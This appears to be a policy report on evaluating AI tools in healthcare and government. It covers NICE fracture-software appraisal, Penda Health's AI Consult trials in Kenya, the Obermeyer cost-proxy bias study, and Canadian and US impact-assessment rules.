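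Companies in the early-use route now normally have up to three years to fill the gaps in their evidence. A NICE board paper says that comparing the cost-effectiveness of several products at once is now standard. As with the fracture software, outside assessors prepare the report. The company answers NICE's questions and may offer a model, whereas Vertex wrote the main submission for exa-cel. Using outside assessors removes one source of bias, but they also make assumptions that decide the result, as PenTAG did about hip operations.

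The assessors do not carry out a distributional cost-effectiveness analysis, so, as with medicines, the committee sees one only if a company volunteers it.

NICE (2025) also planned to put a small number of health technology products through the full appraisal it uses for medicines.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, a social enterprise, runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and often has no senior colleague to ask. Penda's first computerised reminders followed fixed rules, which did not work well for such varied patients. Penda then built a version of AI Consult that gave feedback when a clinician asked for it.

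The later version runs automatically. As the clinical officer fills in the patient's record, OpenAI's GPT-4o model receives it without the patient's name and returns a green signal for no concerns, yellow for a minor issue or red for a possibly serious mistake. The officer can read the advice, copy parts of it into the record or ignore it.

Penda and OpenAI tested this version together in a study of about 40,000 visits, randomly assigning clinicians to work with or without the tool. Korom and colleagues' *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. They also left out important questions about the patient's history 32% less often, according to Citizen Digital's *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds*. All the clinicians surveyed in the AI group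 thought the tool had improved their care. These results are encouraging, but they come from the organisations that supply the model and run the clinics.

The improvement also depended on Penda fitting the tool into clinicians' normal work and actively encouraging them to use it, according to Korom and colleagues. A clinic that bought AI Consult without doing the same might see smaller gains, and an appraisal should count the cost of that encouragement.

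### What happened to the patients

A larger group of researchers, most of them from outside Penda, then ran a trial to see whether patients did better when clinicians used AI Consult (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). They enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025, and randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the tool and 51 to work without it. Research assistants who did not know which officers had the tool phoned patients after 3 and 14 days. Doctors then judged whether treatment had failed, for example because the patient had come back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or received the wrong drug.

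Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that AI Consult led to 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The adjustment reverses the direction of the raw difference, which can happen when the groups are spread unevenly across clinics, as they were here. The busiest clinic saw 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other. Even so, the reversal is another reason to treat the estimate cautiously.

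The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Deaths and hospital admissions were even rarer, occurring in 14 patients with AI Consult and 17 without. Detecting a modest difference in these events would have required more than 100,000 patients.

Agweyu and colleagues also raise a problem that fracture software doesn't have. Nobody has settled which outcome to measure in a trial of a tool that advises on everything from malaria to high blood pressure. A measure for one disease misses most of what the tool does, while a general measure such as treatment failure also depends on much that happens outside the clinic.

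Clinicians' records did improve. A panel of doctors reviewed 2,000 visits and was more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had AI Consult. Officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement could be in what they wrote rather than what they did for the patient. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* presents the improvement as better decisions, which it may be.

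### Scans, minutes and skills

Neither a sensitivity figure nor an error rate shows how a tool changes the work around it. The two assessments covered these indirect effects unevenly:

| Indirect effect | Fracture software | AI Consult trial |
|---|---|---|
| Extra scans, tests and referrals | No data | No clear difference in diabetes tests or referrals to nutritionists; no overall count |
| Time | A few seconds more or less per X-ray | Median of 11 minutes per visit in both groups |
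| Reliance on the tool | No data | Response to 1,000 red alerts |
| Loss of skill | No data | No data |

The NICE committee reasonably thought extra referrals unlikely, because the studies showed no rise in false alarms. But a doctor who disagrees with the software may order a CT scan to settle the matter, and the reader studies could not measure this because they ended before anyone could order a scan.

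A referral can also be the main benefit. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinical officer named Njeri who credits AI Consult with helping her catch a possible heart defect in an infant. A specialist confirmed it and prescribed medicine, and the child may need surgery. An appraisal would have to count the specialist's time and any surgery as costs, and perhaps decades of healthier life as a benefit. A 14-day follow-up would capture very little of these costs and benefits.

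Time savings matter less than AI advertisements might suggest. PenTAG valued ten seconds of a registrar's time at 13.9p, about a seventh of the assumed price of one scan. The committee doubted that even these seconds would be saved in a real clinic, where clinicians also examine the patient and read the notes.

In the Kenyan trial, clinicians more often trusted the AI too little than too much, which is the usual worry. The doctors on the panel rated 92% of the 1,000 red alerts they reviewed as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in 57%. The panel considered their response unjustified in 716 cases. Even if those 716 included every case of full compliance and every alert not rated safe and appropriate, that would leave 439 cases where a clinician did not fully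 follow sound advice.

Penda actively promoted the tool in the first study, whereas the trial offered no extra incentives to use it. This difference may help explain why records improved more clearly than patients' health.

Clinicians could still come to trust these tools too much, especially fracture software, which gives a quick answer that looks certain. A clinician who sees no mark on the image may stop looking and miss a bone tumour. The Society of Radiographers told NICE that these products do not fully check for tumours. The committee suggested that clinicians read each X-ray before looking at the AI result. This is probably the best protection, but it loses most of any time the software saves.

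NICE also wants companies to measure the software's accuracy without a human reader. If clinicians start to accept whatever the software marks, the accuracy of clinicians and software together will move towards that of the software alone. A hospital that knows both figures can notice this.

Loss of skill is harder to detect because it appears only when the tool is unavailable. Three months would have been too short to see much of it in Kenya. Korom and colleagues found some sign that skills improved, since clinicians set off fewer red alerts as the first study went on. They may have been learning medicine from the tool, or learning to write notes that did not trigger alerts. A health service could find out which by occasionally testing the same clinicians without the tool, but neither assessment did this.

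### From fewer errors to cost per QALY

An appraiser who wanted a cost per QALY would find different pieces missing in each case:

| Input | Fracture software | AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on errors | Reader studies outside the UK | Study of about 40,000 visits and expert review of 2,000 |
| Effect on patients' health | Assumptions only | Treatment failure over 14 days |
| Quality of life | Values from earlier studies of fracture patients | Missing |
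| Price of the software | £1 per scan for products with no price | $0.04 per patient for the language model |
| Set-up and training | Experts' guesses, from £1,200 to £120,000 | Missing |
| Later care | Assumptions, including the hip operations | Spending on medicines; hospital care missing |
| Effects beyond the first year | Modelled for hips only | Missing |

NICE has figures for cost per patient and QALYs, but its figures for many of the steps between the X-ray and the patient's recovery are guesses. The Kenyan study observed patients in real clinics but did not measure their quality of life. If AI Consult prevents 5 treatment failures per 1,000 patients, the language model costs $8 per failure prevented. A failure could mean anything from a few more days of fever to death, so to convert this to a cost per QALY, someone would have to estimate how much health a patient loses in a typical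 failure.

The trial suggests that the tool might pay for itself. Antibiotics for patients in the AI group cost about $0.15 less on average, more than the $0.04 for the model. But the researchers decided to analyze antibiotic spending after the trial, along with several other kinds of spending, and the figure leaves out the cost of building, maintaining and supervising the system. The lower cost also doesn't show that antibiotic use fell, because officers may have chosen cheaper drugs.

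For the fracture software, better evidence on false alarms would probably be more useful than another study of sensitivity. Hospitals could find out fairly cheaply how many patients with a suspected hip fracture go on to have a scan, and how many have an operation they did not need. For AI Consult, the first priority is probably to follow patients whose clinicians received a red alert for longer, since the tool is most likely to change those patients' care.

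### Software that changes after approval

Unlike a pill, software may change after NICE approves it. Rayvolve appeared to be poor value for money in PenTAG's model because it raised too many false alarms. Its maker, AZmed, replied that the French study behind those figures had used an outdated version. In another study, its false alarms barely changed. The committee decided that Rayvolve could plausibly be good value too, which was generous, though it had little other evidence.

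The Kenyan trial has the same problem. The researchers tested AI Consult with the May 2025 release of GPT-4o and published their results in June 2026. OpenAI had already reported that scores on HealthBench, its test of medical answers, doubled between GPT-4o and a later model, o3. Agweyu and colleagues therefore describe their results as a benchmark for one point in time and expect newer versions to do better.

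Companies must tell NICE which version of their product they tested, how they will monitor updates, and whether the product changes enough to affect the research. Assessors may use evidence on an older version, but must say how far it still applies. For products that change quickly, NICE's manual also recommends calculating a switching value for the software's performance.

PenTAG's figures for foot and ankle fractures show how this could work. Suppose the software helps readers find 94% of fractures, up from 74%. At £20,000 per QALY, it remains worth £1 per scan as long as readers correctly clear at least 84.8% of healthy patients. BoneView's figure was 86%. An update that lowered it to 84% would turn a small gain into a small loss, even if the software found as many fractures as before. A hospital could test each new version on a stored set of X-rays and compare the result with the 84.8%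 threshold, without waiting for a new appraisal.

The number's accuracy depends on the model used to calculate it, and it would have to be recalculated if treating a false alarm turned out to cost less than PenTAG assumed. Tests on stored X-rays also cannot show how clinicians will react. If an update marks doubtful shadows more often, clinicians might learn to ignore the marks.

For AI Consult, how clinicians respond to alerts may matter more than how good the model is. Doctors already rated 92% of its red alerts as sound, so a better model can raise that share by at most 8 percentage points. Clinicians followed only a fifth of the alerts in full. Penda could therefore see little change in patients' health from a much more capable model, and gain more by persuading clinicians to act on the old one's alerts. Testing the new model alone would not predict its effect on patients.

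It is also unclear who would require such a test in Kenya. The country's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit, which leaves Penda to judge its own updates.

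## A US algorithm that used health spending to measure health need

Fracture software and AI Consult each help with one patient at a time. Many US health systems also use software to choose a few patients out of tens of thousands for extra care. Their care-management programmes give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and more appointments. Because places are expensive, the software scores every patient, and those with the highest scores get priority. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

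*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these products. It found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, although the software did not use race.

### How cost stood in for illness

The software used a year of each patient's insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and past costs, to predict what the patient's care would cost the following year. Health systems treated this prediction as a measure of need. The choice seemed reasonable because sick people generally cost more, the programmes aimed partly to save money, and insurers already held the data. Non-profit hospitals and government agencies used similar software.

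But cost measures the care people receive, which can differ from the care they need. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost an average of $1,801 less a year than White patients' care. The gap was still $1,144 among patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had less inpatient surgery and specialist care, but more emergency visits and dialysis.

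Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of it cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, such as transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. They could not tell how much each one contributes. Whatever the causes, Black patients had lower predicted costs, and therefore lower scores, than equally sick white patients.

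### What the researchers measured

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for its programme. It asked doctors to consider enrolling patients with scores above the 55th percentile.

At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Blood pressure and laboratory tests also showed that Black patients had worse hypertension, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same score. These measurements are a useful check because the illness count includes only diagnosed illnesses. If Black patients see doctors less often, the count probably understates the gap.

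In the study's best-known simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the last patients exchanged were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) wrongly attributes that rise to changing what the software predicts. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses in the year the predictions covered, which could not be known in advance, and it never gave a place to a sick white patient below the cutoff. It shows how large the gap was, but a better prediction would not have produced a share of 46.5%.

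A separate experiment tested better predictions. The researchers trained three new versions of the software on two-thirds of their data, again without race, and tested them on the rest. Each version predicted a different outcome. The table shows what share of all costs and illnesses belonged to the 3% of patients each version ranked highest:

| Outcome predicted | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the top 3% |
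|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients, from 14.1% to 26.7%, and, as expected, found patients with more illness. Surprisingly, the version trained on total cost was barely better than the one trained on illness at finding patients with high avoidable costs, which are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays that good care might prevent. The version trained on avoidable cost did better than both. So even a health system that cared only about saving money had little reason to predict total cost.

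Doctors did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random from each band of scores, at the same rate as its doctors did, the share would have been 18.3%, and by the study's test, chance could easily explain the difference. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%. Requiring a doctor to approve each enrolment would therefore have been a weak safeguard.

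### Which steps of an appraisal would have exposed the fault

The following figures are invented. Two groups have the same number of severely ill patients, but Group B gets less care for the same illness. The software predicts cost perfectly and fills 100 places, all with severely ill patients.

| Invented example | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
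| Severely ill patients | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Patients selected | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Predicted cost per selected patient | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Actual cost per selected patient | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Chronic illnesses per selected patient | 4 | 5 | 4.2 |
| Severely ill patients who get a place | 80% | 20% | 50% |

An appraiser who checked overall accuracy or total savings would find nothing wrong. If the programme saves $2,000 for each of the 100 patients enrolled, it saves $200,000 however the places are divided between the two groups.

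Reporting results by group helps only if the appraiser reports the right result. The cost rows are identical for both groups, and the fault appears only in the last two rows, which measure illness. The real software would also have passed a test based on cost, since among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients later had average costs of $35,541 and white patients $34,059.

Defining the desired outcome, which HM Treasury puts first, is therefore the most valuable step. An official who wrote "find the patients who would benefit most from extra care" beside "predict next year's total cost" would at least have to defend the substitution. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) asks whether the predicted quantity is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs. A busy official might still answer yes, because cost and illness are closely related. The Society of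 Actuaries had compared ten leading products by how well they predicted cost. Comparing levels of illness across groups would show whether the official's answer was right.

Whether Group B gains or loses also depends on the baseline. Both groups in the example gain compared with having no programme, since 20 people in Group B get care they would otherwise have missed, but Group B loses 30 places compared with selecting equally ill patients at the same rate. An appraisal that listed only "buy the software" and "do not buy the software" would not show this loss. The researchers' three versions are in effect the options missing from that list, and a sensitivity analysis would have helped only if it had varied the predicted outcome as those versions do.

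None of this requires the distributional cost-effectiveness analysis that Vertex offered NICE for exa-cel. A table of illness by group would have been enough.

### The manufacturer's response

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which they do not name, only after finishing their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores.

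The researchers and the company then tried a new version that used the same inputs and training method but predicted a combination of health and cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758 illnesses. The company planned to include improvements in a later release. The researchers also offered other organisations free help removing bias from their algorithms, according to NIHCM, the foundation that funded the work. The test result is strong evidence that the fault could be fixed, but it doesn't show how many hospitals received a corrected product or whether more Black patients then got care.

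Later research suggests that the practice has continued. In *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (2023), an insurer describes using algorithms in almost every part of its business, including care management. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) notes that the software for care management programmes is still often designed to predict spending. It also examines the choice of inputs, which can make the problem worse. If people who live far from a hospital use less care but are no healthier, adding distance as an input would improve the software's predictions of cost but worsen its predictions of need.

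The problem extends beyond spending. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) warns that recorded outcomes may reflect who can get care instead of who is ill. A diagnosis, for example, requires a visit to a doctor. None of these works reports how many health systems still rank patients by predicted cost, so the scale of the problem today is unknown.

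### US rules on discrimination by decision tools

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that the software broke no regulator's rule. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule for such tools under the anti-discrimination section of the Affordable Care Act. The rule applies to organisations that receive federal health funding, including any provider paid by Medicare (DLA Piper, 2024).

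The rule, reproduced in AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, begins with a general ban on discriminating through these tools. It then requires organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each. The definition of a tool is broad and, according to McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, includes those that assess health or determine eligibility, which would seem to cover care management scores. HHS does not say how often organisations must check.

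The duty to look for risky tools fits the 2019 case badly, because it starts from a tool's inputs and the fault lay in what the software predicted. A hospital would probably have had to identify the software because its inputs included age and sex. But a hospital working from those inputs would naturally have looked for unfairness by age and sex, and might never have checked race. HHS suggests that organisations ask vendors which inputs a tool uses, but asking what the tool predicts would have been more useful in this case. HHS also suggests reading published research, which would by then have led a hospital to the study.

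These duties took effect in May 2025. That year, the American College of Radiology said that HHS's plans for enforcing them had become unclear, partly because the department had removed guidance from its website. In October 2025 a federal court struck down only the parts of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) confirms that the rest remains in force, which includes the section on decision tools.

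In July 2026, HHS weakened a related protection by ending liability for "disparate impact" under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. A practice has a disparate impact if it harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. The change follows a 2025 presidential order, quoted in the Federal Register (2025), to eliminate such liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". HHS will still treat statistical gaps as evidence when it investigates intentional discrimination.

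Software like the 2019 product would now be very hard to challenge under Title VI, because its bias appears to have been unintentional. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers, notes that HHS changed only its Title VI regulations and did so without first inviting public comment. The general ban in the 2024 rule therefore still stands, but it is unclear whether HHS would use it against an unintended racial gap.

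Hospitals may also find it harder to learn what their software predicts. In October 2026, HHS's health technology office, ONC, stopped requiring "model cards" for AI in certified health software, as Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. A model card is a standard summary of how a model works and how its developer tested it. According to the law firm Reed Smith, ONC had justified the proposal by citing a lack of evidence that the cards were useful in clinical care. That may be true, since a card helps only if someone reads it. But a hospital in this case needed a line stating that the predicted outcome was "total cost". Hospitals must now remember to ask for that information or rely on the vendor to volunteer it.

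### When an organisation has no data on race

Many organisations cannot easily report results by group. Health records may contain missing or incorrect information about race, and some organisations may not collect it at all. Small numbers are a further difficulty. Suppose the number of chronic illnesses has a standard deviation of 3. By a common rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one illness then requires:

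patients needed in each group = 16 × 3² ÷ 1² = 144

If the proportions in the 2019 study held, a health system would need about 27,000 patients to have 144 Black patients in its top 3%. A clinic with 5,000 patients would have about 27 Black patients in that group.

The manufacturer, which had records for 3.7 million people, could run the test once for the clinic and all its other customers. Newer methods may also need less data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested one on this problem of cost and illness, using 1,024 patients, or 3% of the records available. With that sample, the method could help choose a less biased outcome, but it still required data on those patients' race.

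If nobody has that information, an appraiser can group patients by neighbourhood deprivation, as NICE does, but this can hide racial gaps, as it did with exa-cel. A central test can also miss local differences, such as when one hospital's Black patients have unusually good access to specialists.

The other objection is one of principle. HHS argues that liability for unequal effects encourages organisations to balance their numbers by race, and Paula Stannard, who runs its civil rights office, said the department would not pressure hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". This is a serious concern if a hospital responds to a gap by reserving places for one group. The 2019 correction reserved no places. The researchers used race to check the results, but the revised software ranked every patient without it. A hospital could have defended predicting illness without appealing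 to race, because it found sicker patients for a programme meant to help the sick.

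## Assessments that governments require for their own AI: Canada, the United States and the European Union

Some governments now require an assessment of an AI system before their own officials use it. Canada's rules, which took effect in 2019, rely on a scored questionnaire. The United States requires a written impact assessment for systems that strongly influence important decisions. From December 2027, the European Union will require an assessment of a system's effects on fundamental rights. All three assessments apply to the system, not to each piece of advice it gives.

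### Canada's questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete an algorithmic impact assessment before they put an automated system into use. The rule comes from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers that oversees how the government runs. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies it to any technology that "assists or replaces" human judgment in an administrative decision about a client, such as whether to approve a benefit claim. This includes AI advisers, but only when the decision concerns a particular client.

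A department fills in the form when it starts designing the system and again just before launch, then publishes the second version. The current form, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning the steps a department takes to reduce the risk. The answers about risk add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points. The answers about mitigation add up to at most 75. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from its raw score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level:

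| Level | Score | Expected impact | Peer review | Final decision | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none | None | The system may make it | None |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate | At least one expert | The system may make it | None |
| III | 51–75% | High | At least one expert | A person must make it | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high | At least two experts | A person must make it | Treasury Board |

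At every level, departments must test for bias before launch, monitor the results and tell clients how to challenge a decision. From level II, departments must also tell clients that they use an automated system and give anyone they refuse an individual explanation. These duties come from the 2023 text of the directive, which the government has since amended.

The 15% deduction can move a project down a level. A project with 46 points is at 27%, in level II. If it earns at least 60 mitigation points, its score falls to 39.1, or 23%, which puts it in level I, where it no longer needs a peer review. The deduction has some logic, because good safeguards reduce risk. But a department earns many of the mitigation points by reporting that it has a documented process, and at level I no outside expert has to check that the process exists.

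Adding up points also has odd effects. A system with the maximum score on all 20 questions about impact, and no points elsewhere, would get 52 points out of 169, or 31%, which is level II. A system with no points for its data couldn't reach level IV, because the other questions about risk are worth only 114 points, or 67%. Such extremes are unlikely, since most systems that can do serious harm to people also use personal data, but the level still depends heavily on how a system handles data.

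The Secretariat tells departments that don't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. That comes close to counting an uncertain effect as zero, which OMB tells US agencies not to do.

### Peer review

According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, reviewers first check the department's answers and confirm the impact level. They normally need five years of relevant experience and may come from another public body, a university, a campaign group or a contractor. The department chooses the reviewers and may pay them, but the Secretariat warns against two departments reviewing each other's work.

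A review takes perhaps one to three months. Reviewers look at the data, the model, privacy, security and fairness, but do not have to reproduce the system's results. The department must publish the report, or a plain summary of it, before the system launches. The department doesn't have to accept the reviewers' recommendations, and the Secretariat only encourages it to publish a response.

This review is a serious check that many private buyers of AI would never commission. But it starts only at level II, so if a department underestimates the risk, its system may end up in level I, where no reviewer will look for the mistake.

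### A model that sorts employment insurance claims

Employment and Social Development Canada pays benefits to people who have lost their jobs. When new information arrives about a claim, an officer may have to recalculate the benefit. There have been about 300,000 such recalculations a year since 2013, and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. To reduce the backlog, the department trained a machine-learning model to predict whether recalculating an old claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department would close claims the model marked "no change" so that officers could concentrate on the others.

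Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, its published form for this model, gives a raw impact score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The form predates the current scoring. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* set the maximums at 126 and 46. The raw score was therefore 24%, which is level I. The mitigation score was 63%, too low for the deduction. The 30 points came from these answers:

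| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| The system uses personal information | 4 |
| It combines data from several sources | 4 |
| It connects with other IT systems | 4 |
| Other answers about the data | 6 |
| It supports an officer's decision instead of replacing it | 2 |
| Without it, the service would be slow or inefficient | 2 |
| Little or no impact on rights, dignity, health, economic interests or the environment | 5 (one for each) |
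| Any impact is brief and reversible | 2 |
| The decision concerns social assistance | 1 |

Questions about data accounted for 18 of the 30 points. The connection to other IT systems counted four times as much as the effect on claimants' economic interests, although the programme exists to pay them.

Three more points would have put the model in level II, and several answers are open to dispute. The department said its clients were not particularly vulnerable, but they are people who have lost their jobs. It classed the model as supporting an officer, but officers seem to look at claims marked "no change" only in random spot checks or when a claimant contacts them. It gained a mitigation point for saying that the information is used in a closed system with no connection to any other, although it had already reported that the model connects with other IT systems. Level I does not require peer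 review, which would probably have caught this contradiction.

The written answers contain little analysis. The department gave the same paragraph about reducing the backlog in answer to six questions, including those on why the effects on rights and dignity would be small. It reported that it had considered alternatives without automation but named none. It wrote "No trade-offs" when asked about conflicts between claimants' interests and the programme's aims. It had consulted nobody outside the federal government and had not analysed how the data might affect men, women and other groups differently.

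An official reading the form would most want to know how many people lose money. The department wrote that the model correctly identifies claims with no change 90% of the time, and that the worst case is when the model marks a claim "no change" but the person is owed more. The 90% could be the share of closed claims that needed no change, in which case 100 of every 1,000 closures are mistakes. It could also be the share of claims needing no change that the model identifies, which doesn't show how many closures are mistakes. For example, if 800 of 1,000 claims need no change, a model that identifies 720 of them meets the 90% figure whether it wrongly closes none of the other 200 claims or all of them.

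The department could reasonably call the effects reversible because a claimant can ask for a full recalculation. But level I doesn't require the department to tell claimants that it uses a model, so a person who is owed more may have no reason to ask.

The model could still be worth using, because a backlog also harms people. Those owed the most may wait behind thousands of claims that will not change. But nobody can tell from the form whether shorter waits would outweigh the model's mistakes. The public can at least see how thin the reasoning is, because Canada publishes the whole form.

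### The 2025 revision

The Government of Canada rewrote its Algorithmic Impact Assessment questionnaire in 2025, and some of the new questions resemble steps in an appraisal. *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists them. Departments must now report how well the service performs against its current standards and how they expect the system to change that performance, which gives a baseline and an estimated effect. They must also report any complaints about the existing service.

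Other questions require departments to identify any clients who would suffer most and to rate the harm of wrongly including or overlooking someone. For the employment insurance model, that would have meant rating the harm to a person whose increase goes unpaid. Departments must also report whether they have tested the system for people of different genders, ages, races and disabilities, and explain whether any differences they find are justified.

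There is a new question about whether any of the system's variables could stand in for race or another protected characteristic. That question would not have exposed the fault in the US care-management software. The question about performance across groups would have exposed it only if the department had measured illness instead of cost.

Departments that don't know whether their training data is biased or represents their clients can also now answer "unsure" if they explain why, which is better than choosing the lowest score.

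A November 2024 draft from the Government of Canada, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, would require departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where staff override the system, and to use these records to correct problems. The records would provide evidence that a form completed before launch cannot, such as how often an officer rejects the model's answer.

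### How many departments comply

Departments were slow to comply at first. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites an early Globe and Mail report that they had submitted only one assessment, which came from the Treasury Board itself. By August 2024 the total was 22, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024).

It is hard to tell whether 22 is too few. Canada published its first government-wide AI register in November 2025, and Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, counted 409 systems in it across 42 federal organisations. Many of these would not need an assessment, because some are still in development and 86% serve the government's own staff, often for tasks that involve no decision about a client. But an internal tool can need one, as the employment insurance model did. Nobody can calculate a compliance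 rate from these figures without knowing how many systems fall under the directive. Older systems also had a later deadline, which *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for managing AI risk in Canada, gives as 24 June 2026.

The register doesn't make up for missing assessments. Das and colleagues found that its entries describe the technology and its expected efficiency but mostly leave out how staff use their own judgment, what training they get and how they handle uncertain results. They studied only the entries, so some departments may manage these things well without recording them.

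The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that officials who run the Canadian process think the assessments improve when lawyers and programme specialists work on them with computer scientists. IT departments often wrote the early ones alone. The officials cite progress at the immigration department, whose systems account for nearly half of the published assessments. Their view is plausible, but they are judging their own programme.

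### The US test for high-impact AI

In April 2025 OMB issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The memo tells agencies to adopt AI faster and remove unnecessary bureaucracy. It also keeps most of the safeguards from the Biden-era memo it replaced, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out.

The main safeguards apply only to "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, among other things, a person's rights, health, safety or access to public services. OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact, and an agency that disagrees must explain why in writing. Human oversight of the decision does not by itself exempt a system.

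Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment that covers:

- the system's purpose and expected benefit compared with the existing process, supported by figures or a qualitative analysis
- the quality of the data and whether the model suits the task
- possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, both of using the AI and of not using it
- when the agency will reassess the system
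- direct costs and any expected savings
- comments from a reviewer in the agency who did not help develop the system
- the signature of the official who accepts the risk

This is closer to a regulatory impact analysis than the Canadian form. It has a baseline, includes costs and savings, and makes the agency consider the harm of doing without the system. But the agency only has to compare the AI with its existing process. If a simpler set of rules or three more staff would work as well, nothing on the list would reveal that. The signature is also useful because, if something goes wrong, it identifies who accepted the risk.

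An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must tell OMB within 30 days and review the waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary. A small, short pilot is exempt from the requirements if the chief AI officer certifies it, but the agency should still follow them where practicable.

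In late 2025, FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* examined about 20 agencies' plans for complying with the memo. All but three described a process for waivers, but no agency said it had granted one. Agencies differed in how they decided which systems were high-impact. The energy department had written a checklist, while the transportation department consulted a special committee.

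### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place or stop using the system. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* contacted 28 of them and compared their replies with their published lists of AI uses:

| Agency | Position shortly after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Labor | Reported full compliance, with one high-impact system |
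| Veterans Affairs | Reported compliance for 90 systems in use; withdrew or retired four others |
| NASA | Reported compliance for its one system, but its list showed no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one system; gave no information on appeals for its other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one system as not high-impact; had not met all requirements for another |
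| Energy | Reclassified both of its high-impact systems in use |
| General Services Administration | Reported that it had not had to stop any system, but did not list systems by risk |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Published no updated list and did not reply |

The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact systems.

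The deadline had some effect. Veterans Affairs took systems out of use, and the labor department told FedScoop that it had paused or ended any that did not meet the requirements. But some of the departments that stayed silent have very consequential systems. One is Homeland Security, whose agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people from photographs. The department had been partly shut down for more than 50 days in a budget dispute, but agencies had known about the deadline for a year, and similar requirements had been in place since March 2024.

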